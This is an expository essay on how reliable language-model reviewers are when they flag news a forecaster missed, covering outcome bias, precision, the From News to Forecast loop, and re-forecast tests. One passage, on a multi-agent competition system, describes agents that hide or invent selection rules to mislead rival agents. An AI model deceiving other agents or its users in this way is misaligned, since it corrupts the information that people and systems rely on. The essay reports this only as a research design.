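# Using a second language model to find news a forecaster missed, and how reliable such checks are

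## What a missed-news check is and what would make its answer correct

In a missed-news check, a second language model, the *reviewer*, looks for news that a finished forecast should have drawn on but did not. The *forecaster* is the model or system that made the forecast, and a *flag* is one news item that the reviewer reports as missed. The check takes place after the outcome is known, so the reviewer can see how wrong the forecast was. *From News to Forecast* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2024) introduced the check as part of a system that predicts electricity demand, exchange rates, traffic and the price of Bitcoin.

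One of Wang and colleagues' electricity forecasts shows what goes into a check. The task was to predict half-hourly demand in New South Wales for Sunday 10 November 2019. The forecaster received Saturday's demand, a note that neither day was a public holiday, Saturday's weather, a weather forecast for Sunday (a low of about 12°C and a high of about 28°C) and two news items, both about bushfires in the state. Actual demand on Sunday included values such as 6592.6, 6467.0 and 6312.3. Wang and colleagues print their reviewer's prompts for an exchange-rate forecast, but the same structure applies here. The reviewer would get the two bushfire items, the whole pool of news from around that date, the actual demand and the forecaster's error for each half-hour. It would be told to "determine if any news has been missed" and to give each item's time and a possible reason.

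Wang and colleagues collected 380,560 articles from 2015 to 2023 for their two Australian tasks, or more than a hundred a day. With that many to choose from, a capable language model can nearly always name an article and tell a plausible story about it. Whether the story is correct depends on why the forecast went wrong.

### Four causes of a forecast error

Some measures first. For a quantity such as demand, with actual values yᵢ and predicted values ŷᵢ over n time steps:

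- Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of the misses: (1/n) Σ |yᵢ − ŷᵢ|.
- Root mean squared error (RMSE) gives large misses more weight: √[(1/n) Σ (yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²].

The usual measure of accuracy for a yes-or-no forecast is the Brier score, (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. Lower scores are better.

A missed-news check looks for missing evidence as the cause of a forecast error. Suppose an aluminium smelter, which uses a great deal of power, announced on Friday that it would shut for the weekend, but the article reporting this never reached the forecaster. Sunday's prediction would be too high, and the article would have fixed it.

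The forecaster may also have the right evidence and misread it. One of the two bushfire items in the New South Wales input mentions lost infrastructure, which lowers demand, in the same sentence as firefighting and emergency communications, which raise it. A forecaster could easily get the net direction wrong, and a third article about the fires would not help much.

The model itself can also cause forecast errors. In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026) gave six versions of one language model the same 965 questions and background text. The untrained version had an average Brier score of 0.1861, and the best of the five trained versions had 0.1648. Since every version had the same news, the difference in scores came from the model. A reviewer checking the untrained version's worst forecasts could still have found articles to flag as missed.

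The last cause is chance. Millions of people decide when to cook or switch on a heater, and no newspaper reports these decisions in advance.

Statisticians can divide forecast error in a roughly similar way. In *Bias, Information, Noise*, Satopää, Salikhov and colleagues (2021) used data from forecasting tournaments sponsored by the US intelligence community to build a model with three components. Bias is a systematic lean in the probabilities, information is the valid signal in the forecasts, and noise is scatter unrelated to the outcome. These components match the four causes only loosely, since low information could mean that the forecaster never saw the news or that it saw the news but drew nothing from it. The method also needs many forecasts. Turtel and colleagues fitted it to 4,825, whereas the reviewer in a missed-news check has to diagnose the error from one.

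That is a hard thing to do, because a single large error is compatible with all four causes. The Brier score makes the role of chance easy to see. Let q be the probability that the best possible use of the available evidence would support. The expected score of a forecast p is then

(p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Better evidence or a better model can shrink the first term, but nothing available at the time can shrink the second. Suppose a forecaster reports 10% and that is exactly right. The event still happens one time in ten, and the forecaster then scores 0.81, where 1 is the worst possible score, even though it missed nothing. A forecaster can also miss two important articles whose effects cancel, and still report the right probability.

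*ForecastCompass* (Chang, Du and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about event forecasts generally. A question's outcome does not directly show which factors the forecaster lacked and which it misused.

How often missing news is the true cause of a bad forecast will vary by subject, and the evidence for electricity is mixed. In *From Long News to Accurate Forecast*, Liu, Kang and colleagues (2026) compared their news-reading system with N-BEATS, a neural network that sees only past values. On electricity demand, the RMSE was 372.32 with news and 374.55 without, a difference of less than 1%. They attribute the small difference to daily, weekly and seasonal cycles, which make demand largely predictable from its own history. Wang and colleagues found a larger improvement, with RMSE falling from 336 to 280 when they added selected articles, but most of the error remained. A reviewer that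 attributes every bad electricity forecast to missing news will probably be wrong most of the time.

### What counts as a material omission

A flag is correct if it identifies a *material omission*, which is an item that was available before the forecast was made (the cut-off time), was not contained or restated in the forecaster's input, and would have improved the forecast in expectation.

**The news must have been available before the cut-off time.** *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (Xu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a forecaster's information set as what is available strictly before the time of decision, and admits only forecasts that depend solely on that information. The same limit must apply to the news a reviewer flags as missed. For example, one question Turtel and colleagues used was whether the Trump administration would announce a suspension or end of its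 50% tariffs on Indian imports before 1 March 2026, with a cut-off of 15 January. An article from 20 January about the tariff talks would not count as missed news, however informative it was, because the forecaster could not have read it.

**News counts as missed only if the input neither contains it nor restates it in another form.** Suppose the reviewer of the New South Wales forecast flags a Saturday article headed "Warm Sunday on the way". The forecaster never received that article, but it did receive a forecast high of 28°C, which gave it the same information. Past values can also restate news. If a factory closed in October, the demand figures that a November forecast starts from already reflect the closure, so an article about it adds little.

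A story counts as missed only if using it would be expected to improve the forecast. A case study in *Can Competition Enhance the Proficiency of Agents Powered by Large Language Models* (2025) lists the stories that a language model picked as relevant to electricity demand in New South Wales on 25 October 2020. One was about a government ruling on a controversial Netflix film. The model's reasoning was that the story pointed to the growing importance of digital entertainment, which could raise demand from data centres in the long run. The case study counts the list with this story as an improvement on a shorter list without it. But the story probably would not have improved a forecast of one day's demand, so a reviewer that flagged it as missed would be wrong.

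In the third condition, "in expectation" means averaged over everything that could have happened given the evidence at the time, weighted by how likely it was. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 30%, the forecaster reports 30%, and the event happens. The Brier score is 0.49. A dramatic but uninformative article that pushed the forecast up to 50% would have improved the score to 0.25, so the article looks like an obvious omission to a reviewer who knows the result. But over many such questions, a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25, while a forecast of 30% averages 0.21, so the article would have made the forecaster worse.

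A reviewer that flags the article anyway shows *outcome bias*, judging a decision by how it turned out instead of by what the decision-maker could know at the time. *Hindsight bias* is the related tendency to see an outcome as more predictable once you know it. *Lessons from Luck* (Nakayashiki, 2026) takes outcome bias from Baron and Hershey (1988) and hindsight bias from Fischhoff (1975), both studies of human judgement. In a missed-news check, hindsight bias can easily make an ambiguous article look like a clear warning, and outcome bias can then make leaving it out look like a mistake. The standard prompt encourages both biases because it gives the reviewer the actual values and the errors along with the news.

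### Measuring the reviewer

The scores above grade the forecaster. The reviewer needs measures of its own, and there are three that matter here:

- The *detection rate* is the share of real omissions that the reviewer flags.
- The *false-alarm rate* is the share of forecasts with no material omission in which the reviewer flags something anyway.
- *Precision* is the share of flags that are real omissions.

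Precision, the share of flags that are correct, matters to someone acting on a flag, and it depends heavily on how common omissions are. In an invented example, 100 of 1,000 forecasts have a material omission, and a reviewer that raises at most one flag per forecast has a detection rate of 80% and a false-alarm rate of 30%. It finds 80 of the real omissions and raises 270 false flags on the other 900 forecasts, so its precision is 80 out of 350, or about 23%. If 500 of the 1,000 forecasts had an omission, the same reviewer's precision would be about 73%. A reviewer that does well on a subject where news matters a lot could therefore be mostly wrong about electricity if material omissions are rarer there, even with the same detection and false-alarm rates.

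A high detection rate is also easy to get by flagging something every time. The false-alarm rate has to be read next to it.

### What happens to a flag

Some flags go to an analyst who wants to know why Sunday's forecast was off. A false flag wastes some of the analyst's time or leads them to believe a wrong explanation, but it doesn't change Monday's forecast.

Other flags change the *selection rules*, the written instructions on which news to give the forecaster (some papers call them its "logic"). Wang and colleagues use flags this way. Their final rules for electricity list a lightning strike in Sydney and the start of the Vivid Sydney festival among events that load forecasts have historically left out. A remark about particular days thus becomes an instruction for choosing news on every later day. If the reviewer overlooks a real omission, the rules stay the same, but a false flag makes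 them worse until somebody notices.

There is some evidence that badly selected news can make forecasts worse. When Wang and colleagues gave their forecaster unfiltered news, its RMSE on electricity rose to 408, from 336 with no news. One false flag will do far less damage than removing the filter altogether. But Liu and colleagues criticise the 2024 system for accepting each supplementary article without a quality check, and warn that low-value articles can, over the long term, corrupt what the system retrieves.

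Flags can also be stored in a memory that the forecaster reads before later forecasts. *LLM Agents for Time-Series* (Chen, Qin and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes several kinds of memory, and the risk depends on which kind holds the flag. An evidence log records what happened in one decision process, including the evidence retrieved and any validation results, so a flag stored there keeps its context. Analysis strategies are reusable advice, for instance about which features to look at. A flag stored as a strategy may reach a later forecaster as general guidance, without any record of the one bad Sunday that produced it.

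Nakayashiki measured the effect of a misleading stored lesson on language models choosing between a more and a less reliable tool for a routine task unrelated to forecasting. After the better tool had failed by chance, models chose the worse one in 11.6% of cases if their memory held a lesson written from that failure, and in 0.4% if it held an irrelevant note. The size of the effect may well differ in forecasting from news, which is a messier task. But these models could see the full record of both tools' reliability, and a forecaster that reads an old flag will often have no comparable record to check it against.

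## From News to Forecast: the system that asks a second model for missed news

Wang and colleagues presented their system at the NeurIPS 2024 machine-learning conference. It uses two models from 2023. The reviewer is OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, and the forecaster is a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2, which they trained further for each task. The models available in late 2026 are far more capable, so the system's results are a poor guide to what a current reviewer could do. Its design matters more than its results because later systems have reused its data, its loop and its practice of asking a second model what news was missing, and a stronger reviewer using the same prompts would still have most of the problems described below.

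### The loop

An ordinary forecasting model learns how the next value in a series depends on the earlier ones. Wang and colleagues write this as P(xₜ₊₁ | x₀:ₜ), the probability of the next value given all the values so far, and then add news:

P(xₜ₊₁ | x₀:ₜ ; e₀:ᵤ)

Here e₀:ᵤ is a series of events described in text. The past values, the selected articles and supplementary facts such as the weather go into one prompt. The forecaster generates its prediction as a string of digits, much as a chatbot generates a sentence.

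Llama 2 reads and writes numbers one digit at a time, so a wrong first digit can turn 6592.6 megawatts into 7592.6, an error of 1,000 megawatts that has nothing to do with news. A reviewer diagnosing the error would see only that the forecast was 1,000 megawatts too high.

The loop runs as follows:

1. A language model selects news for each forecast, following the written selection rules.
2. The forecaster trains on past values paired with the selected news (this further training is called fine-tuning).
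3. The forecaster predicts a validation split, a set of periods held back from the training data.
4. The reviewer compares the predictions with the actual values and looks for missed news.
5. The reviewer rewrites the selection rules.
6. The selection starts again under the new rules, and the forecaster trains again on the result.

Using a validation split in step 3 is sensible because the reviewer has to see actual values. If those values came from the final test period, the new rules could encode the test answers.

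Fine-tuning is the slow part of the loop. Wang and colleagues say on their code page that it takes about one day on a single A100, a data-centre graphics chip. Four rounds would take about four days, and a separate training run for every flagged article would take far longer, so the loop tests many flags together. A round may change many rules at once, and it produces one new set of error figures for all the changes combined.

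Space in the forecaster's prompt is also tight. The example training command on the code page sets a limit of 2,048 tokens, the word fragments and single digits that the model processes. A day of half-hourly demand takes about 340 tokens, and an electricity example needs two such days, one as input and one as the answer. That leaves perhaps 1,000 words for the instructions, the weather and all the news. Even a relevant article added because of a flag can therefore do harm if it pushes out a more useful one.

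### The reviewer's prompts

The reviewer receives a fixed sequence of prompts. These explain the task and give background on the forecast, then provide the selected news, the full pool of news, and the actual values with the errors. After identifying the missed items, the reviewer turns them into new selection rules in response to a final prompt.

Part of this check is mechanical. A missed article has to be in the full pool but not in the selected news, and a short program could list every article that fits, though the list would be long. The language model then judges which of those articles mattered, and it can see the forecast errors when it does. The system doesn't also ask it to pick out the important articles before it sees the actual values. Comparing the two answers would show how much knowing the outcome changed its selection.

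The exchange-rate example that Wang and colleagues print with the prompts involves a COVID-19 lockdown in Brisbane. A lockdown is easy to flag because it closes businesses in Australia's third-largest city, which could lower expectations for the country's growth and interest rates. Lower interest rates tend to weaken a currency. This explanation is plausible, but it would sound just as plausible on a day when the Australian dollar fell for an unrelated reason.

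A reviewer would first need to know when the lockdown was announced to judge whether it was a material omission. The Queensland government announced each of Brisbane's lockdowns in 2021 only hours before it began. A forecast made the evening before the announcement could not have used it, but it could have used reports of rising case numbers.

If the announcement did come before the cut-off, currency traders would have read it too, and they react to public news within minutes. The latest exchange rate in the forecaster's input would already reflect their view of the lockdown, and the article would add something only if the market had underreacted or if the last rate in the input came from before the announcement. This seems to me the biggest difficulty with flags for exchange rates. Most public news is already in the price by the time a daily forecast is made, so the reviewer needs a reason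 to think this item was an exception.

There may be more usable news for exchange rates than the argument from fast markets suggests. Liu and colleagues' news-reading system barely beat a news-free model on electricity, but it did much better on exchange rates. Its error there was 17% below that of LightGBM, the best of the models they tested that used only past values. This result doesn't show whether a lockdown in Brisbane was part of the usable news.

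### Did the forecasts improve?

Wang and colleagues report the forecaster's RMSE after each round of the loop. The first round uses the starting rules, so the reviewer can affect the results only from the second round on.

| Round | Electricity | Exchange rate | Traffic | Bitcoin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 313.89 | 6.61 | 4.36 | 4.12 |
| 2 | 287.35 | 6.46 | 4.36 | 3.67 |
| 3 | 303.03 | 7.69 | 4.22 | 3.75 |
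| 4 | 280.39 | 6.60 | – | – |

The columns use different scales, so errors can only be compared within a column. Electricity errors are in megawatts, exchange-rate errors are multiplied by 1,000, traffic errors are multiplied by 100, and Bitcoin errors are scaled down. An exchange-rate figure of 6.46 therefore means a typical error of about 0.0065.

Electricity forecasts improved by 10.7% from the first round to the last, Bitcoin forecasts by 9.0% and traffic forecasts by 3.2%. The exchange rate forecasts ended with almost the same error they started with. The improvement was not steady, although Wang and colleagues describe the results as "progressively improved" in their conference slides. Across the table's ten steps from one round to the next, the error fell six times, rose three times and stayed the same once. The largest rise was 19%, in the exchange rate's third round, after a review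 that was meant to lower the error.

Most of the benefit of choosing the news well came before the reviewer had flagged anything. The electricity error was 336.41 with no news and 407.86 with unfiltered news. Selecting news under the starting rules brought it down to 313.89, which is 94 lower than with unfiltered news. The reviews after that cut it by another 33.5, to 280.39 in the best round.

Some of the damage from unfiltered news may come from its length, because the prompt has little room. But newer models with more room can also do worse when given more to read. *Future Is Unevenly Distributed* (2025) gave GPT-5, Claude 3.7 and other models up to ten news snippets per question, all from before the question was created. The snippets improved forecasts in some subjects, including finance and sport, and made them worse in others, including entertainment and technology. *Do Language Models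 Update their Forecasts with New Information?* (2025) compared models that saw only the latest news item on a question with models that saw the whole sequence. The longer history brought no consistent gain, and it often made some of the larger models less likely to revise a forecast in the same direction as human forecasters. Both studies used questions about events, which are quite different from half-hourly electricity demand. Still, their results make it hard to defend a reviewer's habit of flagging items on the assumption that an extra article can't hurt.

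In the electricity results, round 4 had the lowest RMSE, but round 2 had lower mean absolute error and lower mean absolute percentage error, which expresses each miss as a share of the actual value. This means that round 4 had fewer or smaller large misses but did a little worse the rest of the time. We might expect this pattern if the new rules caught some rare, disruptive events but also added useless articles on ordinary days. It could also be chance, and the averages can't distinguish the two. An error breakdown by day would help, especially one that separated days with a flagged event from days without.

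### Which data chose the best round

In the table comparing their system with other forecasting methods, Wang and colleagues report an RMSE for each domain that matches its best round, which was the second for the exchange rate and Bitcoin, the third for traffic and the fourth for electricity.

Choosing the best round using validation data is fine if the reported error comes from separate test data. Choosing it using the test data makes the reported error too low, because this favors rounds that did well on that data by chance.

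The code page does not show which of these happened. Its example commands use the same file, AU_load_with_News_test.json, as validation data during fine-tuning and as data for the final test. Someone who ran the fine-tuning command would see the forecaster's performance on the test file every 200 training steps, and the command saves copies of the model at the same interval. It does not automatically pick the best copy, but a person choosing which copy to test would already have the test results. These commands are examples for other users, with placeholder paths, and may differ from those that produced the published figures.

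Choosing the best round instead of the last accounts for nearly all of the exchange rate's gain, but little of the gains in the other datasets. Always taking the last round would shrink the exchange rate's improvement over the first round from 2.3% to 0.2%, and Bitcoin's from 10.9% to 9.0%. Electricity and traffic would be unchanged, since their last rounds were their best.

Random variation is a bigger worry. Each round retrains the forecaster on different text, and even slightly different training text can noticeably change a model's errors. Suppose that rewriting the rules did nothing for electricity and that the RMSE varied randomly with a standard deviation of 15, about the spread of the four published figures. The best of four rounds would then be, on average, about 15 below a typical round. The actual best round was 16 below the average of the four. A real improvement could easily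 produce the same four numbers, so they are too few to tell whether the gains are noise. Running each round several times with different random seeds would have shown whether a drop from 313.89 to 280.39 is unusual, but each run would have taken a day.

### Flags with nothing to explain

The bigger question is whether the flags were right, and the printed material gives several reasons for doubt. The first is the reviewer's answer form, which has places for a missed item, its time and the reason it mattered, but no entry for "nothing missed". A reviewer could still leave the form empty or add a remark. But a model trained to follow instructions will tend to fill it in, and the prompt does not state that an empty answer could be correct.

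A reviewer that always reports an omission has a false-alarm rate of 100%, since it also flags every forecast that has none. If it raises one flag per forecast and only 20% of the forecasts have a material omission, at least four flags in five will be false, however capable the reviewer is. The simple remedy is to give the reviewer an explicit option to report no omission and tell it that this will often be the right answer.

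Two of the flags that Wang and colleagues print suggest that this problem occurs in practice. In both, the reviewer flagged missed news even though its own reasoning described little or no forecast error. For an Australian exchange-rate forecast, it flagged Saudi Arabia's goal of becoming carbon neutral, while citing "zero deviation" between the forecast and the actual value.

In their slides, Wang and colleagues present the same flag as a success. They use it to illustrate how the reviewer "helps identify hidden, unexpected, or counterintuitive events", explaining that the Saudi goal affects oil prices and, through them, Australia's economy and currency. This explanation is partly plausible, because Australia exports a lot of energy, and oil prices and the Australian dollar sometimes move together. But the Saudi target year is 2060, and it is hard to see why such a distant pledge would move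 the currency on one particular day. More importantly, the forecast was right without the article. At most, this kind of news might help on some other day, and showing that would require evidence from other days.

One could defend flags like this because the reviewer also suggests topics that might improve the rules, besides diagnosing errors. For that purpose, it may not matter whether this particular forecast went wrong. I think suggesting topics is a reasonable use of a language model, but it is brainstorming, and the prompt presents it as diagnosis. Someone who reads "missed news" next to a forecast will assume that missing the article made the forecast worse.

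Another complication is that several of the printed exchange-rate examples fall on Sundays, when the currency market is closed for most or all of the day. Wang and colleagues list 1,825 time steps for the exchange-rate series from 2018 to 2022. Those years had 1,826 days, only about 1,300 of them weekdays, so the series must include weekends. Series like this usually fill the weekend gap by repeating Friday's rate.

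If this series works that way, a forecast for Sunday mostly tests whether the model copies Friday's number. Saturday's news can't change a rate that was fixed on Friday, though it may well affect Monday's. It would therefore be wrong to flag a Saturday article as the cause of a Sunday error. An error of zero on a Sunday might also mean only that the market was shut. The reviewer could avoid these mistakes if the prompt listed which days had trading, or if the check skipped the days that had none.

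The pool of news is also a problem because it includes articles from the day of the prediction. Some of those will have appeared after the cut-off and may even report the movement that the forecaster was meant to predict.

These problems don't prove that most of the flags were false. The paper prints only a handful of flags, chosen to show how the system works, and a larger sample might look better or worse. Wang and colleagues did not score any flag against a known answer, so their reviewer's detection rate, false-alarm rate and precision are all unknown.

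### Follow-ups with newer reviewers

The obvious next experiment would be to replace GPT-4 Turbo with a newer reviewer while keeping the prompts, data and forecaster the same. The follow-ups that use the same data change too many things at once to isolate the effect of a newer reviewer.

*Can Competition Enhance the Proficiency of Agents Powered by Large Language Models* comes fairly close. It uses GPT-4o to select news and revise the rules, and a 7-billion-parameter Llama model to forecast. One of its baselines, based mainly on the 2024 system, had an electricity RMSE of 438.45, while Wang and colleagues report 280.39 for theirs. The two papers divide the data into training and test periods differently, so their forecasters were tested on different days, and some days are much harder to predict than others. The gap therefore doesn't amount to a failed replication, but it does show that an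 RMSE of 280 can't be carried over from one set-up to another. The competition system also adds a test, which the original loop lacks, that removes a new rule and checks whether the forecasts get worse.

Liu and colleagues used DeepSeek V3.2, a Chinese model from late 2025, as the reviewer. The reviewer identifies a category of news that seems to be missing, and the system retrieves several candidate articles in that category. A smaller model ranks them by how likely each is to reduce the error. The system adds the top-ranked article to the forecaster's news, but uses it to update the selection rules only if the validation error falls.

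The researchers trained the ranking model by adding candidate articles to the forecaster's news and recording whether the RMSE went down. This is much closer to a test of individual flags than anything in the 2024 system. The share of candidates that lowered the error would be a rough estimate of precision, although an article can lower the error by luck. But the labels were used for training, and the published comparison is about speed. With the ranking model, the system needed an average of 1.67 steps to reach a target error, against 2.22 when it added news without guidance. The number of steps fell by 38% for Bitcoin, 35% for the exchange rate, 13% for electricity and 3% for traffic. Some candidate articles were evidently more useful than others, and it helped to check them before accepting them. The result doesn't show how often DeepSeek was right that a category of news was missing.

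In *CompEvo* (2026), a more recent system, several agents compete to write better selection rules, and a separate language model compares each agent's new rules with its old ones. It gives one point if the strategy has changed, for example because the rules now put a different driver first, and another if the new rules bring in new causal cues or reorganise the evidence. Its prompt includes the instruction "Your job is not to judge whether the logic is good". The agents also see a reward for their recent performance, so accuracy still counts elsewhere in the system. But this judge would give full marks to a dramatic rewrite prompted by a false report of missed news, and zero to a correct decision to leave the rules alone. Rewarding change in this way is strange in a loop whose reviewer already has trouble reporting that nothing was missed.

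*TimeXL* (NeurIPS 2025) also has a language model compare predictions with the actual values. This reviewer looks for inconsistencies and noise in the forecaster's text, and another model uses its feedback to refine the text. Reviewing existing text seems easier to do well than finding missed news, because the reviewer can point to the passage it flags, while a missed-news reviewer has to make a claim about what would have happened if the forecaster had read something else.

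### Better forecasts and accurate flags

The published forecasts got better when the system acted on the flags, which is evidence for the loop as a whole but doesn't show that the flags were mostly right. Electricity and Bitcoin forecasts improved by around a tenth between the first round and the last. Even with the doubts about noise, I'd guess that revising the rules in response to errors did some good.

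One reason is that a few good flags can outweigh many bad ones. Suppose a review of the electricity forecasts produces ten flags, and assume for simplicity that their effects on the RMSE add up. Two flags are correct, and each leads to a rule that cuts the RMSE by 17. The other eight are false, and each raises it by 1. The RMSE falls by 26, almost exactly the drop between the first and second rounds in the table, even though only 20% of the flags were correct. Ten correct flags worth 2.6 each would produce the same drop, so the RMSE alone doesn't show how many flags were correct. But an analyst who reads the flags one at a time would be badly misled if only two of the ten were correct.

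A false flag can also lead to a good rule. Suppose the reviewer blames a bad forecast on a missed storm warning, when the real cause was a digit error in the forecaster's output. The flag may still produce a rule to include storm warnings, which would improve later forecasts because storms affect electricity demand. Asking the reviewer for better rules may draw on its broad knowledge of electricity, whether or not it has correctly identified the cause of a particular error.

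A fairly simple way to test this is to run the loop twice, once as usual and once with the reviewer's errors shuffled between dates, so that Tuesday's forecast comes with Friday's errors. Everything else stays the same, including the number of rewrites. If the forecasts improve just as much with the shuffled errors, the gains came from rewriting the rules with a knowledgeable model, and the diagnosis of particular forecasts contributed little. If the gains shrink or vanish, the real errors gave the reviewer useful information. That would not show that each flag was right, but it would rule out the explanation that rewriting alone produced the gains.

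A correct flag may also fail to improve later forecasts. The final electricity rules include the Vivid Sydney festival and a lightning strike. The festival happens most years on dates known in advance, so a rule about it could help again. A particular lightning strike won't recur, and by the time a newspaper reports the next one, most of its effect on demand may be over, so correctly flagging the first may not help the forecaster. The forecaster may also misinterpret a good article.

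The RMSE figures are useful for deciding whether to run this kind of loop, and they tentatively support doing so for electricity and Bitcoin. They are close to useless for deciding whether to believe a flag, because that requires knowing how the forecast changes when the flagged article is added and everything else stays fixed.

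## Checking a lesson by running the forecast again

A *re-forecast test* runs the forecaster twice, once with an article or rule and once without it, to measure how much that article or rule changes the forecast. The competition system that reuses Wang and colleagues' data includes such a test for changes to its selection rules. A 2026 system from the travel company Trip.com gets similar information with less computation by saving each forecast before revising it.

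### Removing one new rule at a time

In the competition system, which Zhang and colleagues present in *Can Competition Enhance the Proficiency of Agents Powered by Large Language Models*, ten agents each have their own selection rules and their own forecaster. After each round the agents publish their rules for the others to read, but they may hide some rules or make some up. An agent that copies a rival's made-up rule will choose worse news, so the system needs a way to catch bad rules. Its method, multi-stage reflection, has three stages:

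1. The agent rewrites its rules after reading its rivals' rules and seeing how it ranked.
2. The system lists every change between the old rules and the new ones. It takes out one change at a time, reruns the forecaster on a random sample of series and measures the percentage error. A change is "good" if removing it makes the forecasts worse, and "bad" if removing it makes them better.
3. Good changes stay. A language model reconsiders each bad change and decides whether to delete it.

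Unlike the 2024 loop, the system calculates a separate error figure for every change, which is a clear advance. This is practical because the system doesn't retrain the forecaster for each test.

However, skipping the retraining means that the forecaster in the test has learned only from news that the old rules selected. If a new rule brings in a type of article that the forecaster has never trained on, the forecaster may use it badly at first, and the test could label a useful rule "bad".

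Rules about rare events have the opposite problem. A change that makes no difference counts as good, so a rule about lightning strikes would pass if the sample contained no lightning. Two new rules that bring in the same misleading articles also both stay, because removing either one alone changes nothing.

The published formula also contains a mistake, or at least an ambiguity. It labels a change good when removing it gives a lower or equal score, but the text describes that score as a percentage error, where lower is better. Read literally, the formula would approve harmful changes. The written explanation and the prompt both label the changes correctly, so this is probably a misprint, but anyone rebuilding the system should check the sign.

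The third stage is harder to defend. The language model receives the label, the size of the measured effect, the related news, the past values and the actual value that the forecaster was trying to predict. It can then keep a change that made the forecasts worse. Zhang and colleagues added this stage to avoid rejecting too many changes, and a "bad" label from a small sample may well be noise. But more reruns would deal with noise better than a model that has already been shown the actual value. That model is in much the same position as Wang and colleagues' reviewer, whose judgement a re-forecast test is supposed to check. The stage also reconsiders only changes labelled "bad", so it can't catch one that passed by luck.

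### Did the test improve the forecasts?

Zhang and colleagues compared the complete system with a version that had only the first stage. These are the RMSE figures:

| Dataset | First stage only | Complete system | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity | 443.25 | 364.52 | 18% |
| Exchange rate (×100) | 5.98 | 0.61 | 90% |
| Traffic (×100) | 7.55 | 3.21 | 57% |
| Bitcoin (scaled down) | 4.16 | 3.71 | 11% |

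Most of the 90% improvement in the exchange-rate forecasts comes from the weakness of the comparison. Without the test, forecasts of the Australian dollar were off by 6.6% on average over a seven-day horizon. Repeating the latest rate would usually do much better than that.

The electricity result depends on when training stops. The complete system made three passes through the training data, and its error was 364.52 after the second pass but 439.80 after the third. The third-pass error is less than 1% below the error of the version without the test.

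For traffic, the complete system hardly improved, going from 3.26 to 3.21. The version without the test finished more than twice as bad as that starting point. Perhaps the test mainly prevented damage, which would make sense in a system whose agents deceive each other. A missed-news reviewer can make mistakes but isn't trying to deceive, so a test might have less damage to prevent there.

Another reason for caution is that removing any other major component raised the error on electricity about as much. The error was between 439 and 451 whether the missing part was the test, the agents' freedom to mislead each other, the information about their ranking or the elimination of weak agents. The comparison also removes the second and third stages together, so it can't separate the value of the reruns from that of the language model's final decision.

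Zhang and colleagues used 80% of the data for training, 10% for validation and 10% for testing. They don't report how many series each rerun used or which part of the data those series came from. The source matters because a forecaster that has already trained on a series may partly reproduce the answer from memory, with or without the news. Using series from the final test period would be an even bigger problem.

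### Keeping the forecast from before a revision

*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the Trip.com system, which saves the data needed for such a comparison as it runs. TimesFM, a general-purpose forecasting model, produces a baseline forecast, and a language-model agent revises it, recording its reason and evidence for each revision. One table holds the baseline, the revised forecast and, later, the actual values, so the effect of a revision can be measured by subtraction.

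The published cases all concern daily ticket sales on one air route in China. The evidence was a holiday calendar and past sales, with no news articles, but the same record-keeping would work for news. For the 2026 Spring Festival, TimesFM forecast sales near their normal level. The agent looked up the previous year's festival, when sales had dropped sharply, and lowered the forecast. This reduced the mean absolute error over the holiday from 857 to 102, in rescaled units.

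When a revision makes the error larger, the system asks a language model for a one-sentence lesson. The prompt contains the event, the agent's reason and action, and the average baseline, revised and actual values. This request is better grounded than a request for missed news, because the system has already measured that the forecast got worse. But a sensible revision can also increase the error by chance, and the system asks for a lesson even then. The agent's instructions rank such lessons above sales figures from the same holiday in earlier years, so a lesson from one unlucky week could outweigh several years of data.

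The bigger limitation for missed news is that the comparison covers only evidence the agent used. Suppose a railway line closes and sends thousands of travellers to the airport, but the agent never looks for railway news. Neither the baseline nor the revised forecast accounts for the closure, so both are too low, and comparing them can't show that the closure was missed. Somebody first has to suggest the closure as a possible cause, and then the forecaster has to run again with that information.

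Liao and colleagues tested their memory component on three consecutive weeks in January 2026, none with a major holiday. The first week supplied the first memory entry. In the second week the mean absolute error was 176.19 with memory and 172.03 without, so memory made the forecast about 2% worse. In the third week the error was 60.10 with memory and 92.94 without, so memory reduced the error by 35%.

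These two comparisons cover one route and don't test lessons about evidence. The stored entries were ratios of actual sales to the baseline, 1.025 for the first week and 1.181 for the second. The agent could see from these that TimesFM had been forecasting too low and by how much. That's useful, but a simple correction for recent errors might have had the same effect without a language model.

### A re-forecast test for one article

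A flagged article is, by definition, missing from the original input, so the test has to add it. Let x be the original input, a the flagged article and y the outcome. The forecaster makes R runs with each version of the input, and L is the loss, such as squared error. The effect of the article is

(1/R) Σᵣ [L(fᵣ(x), y) − L(fᵣ(x + a), y)]

where fᵣ is the forecast in run r. This is the loss without the article minus the loss with it, averaged over the runs. A positive result means that the article reduced the error. The model, the instructions and all the other evidence must stay the same.

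If the forecaster searches the web, keeping the evidence the same is difficult because a second search may return different pages. Tao, Li and Fan (2026) solve this in *ForecastGym* by saving what four commercial search services return for open prediction-market questions and replaying those results later. They can then change the model, the search service or the memory while keeping everything else fixed.

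Tao and colleagues had a language model that knew the outcomes examine 111 cases in which the forecasters did much worse than the market. The model named a fact that would have improved the forecast and checked whether the forecasters had seen it. On this basis, Tao and colleagues attribute nearly three times as much of the gap with the market to missed public information as to misreading. They didn't add the missing facts and run the forecasts again, though their data would suit that test well.

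One of their examples shows why that step matters. A question asked whether more than 225 ships would pass through the Panama Canal in a certain week. All the models had read that the canal's limits allowed at most 226, so the answer could be yes only if traffic reached that maximum. Three of them still put the probability between 43% and 60%, while the market put it at 6%. If the search had failed to find the limits, a judge could easily have blamed the missing fact, even though adding it would have done little for a forecaster that misread it this badly.

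Repeated runs are necessary because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026) measured this on forecasts of whether cancer trials would be completed. The typical standard deviation between runs was about 2 percentage points, which is small enough to manage with a few repeats. But a DeepSeek model's forecasts jumped between 0% and 100% on 21% of the trials. With a forecaster like that, one run with the article and one without could differ enormously even if the article had no effect.

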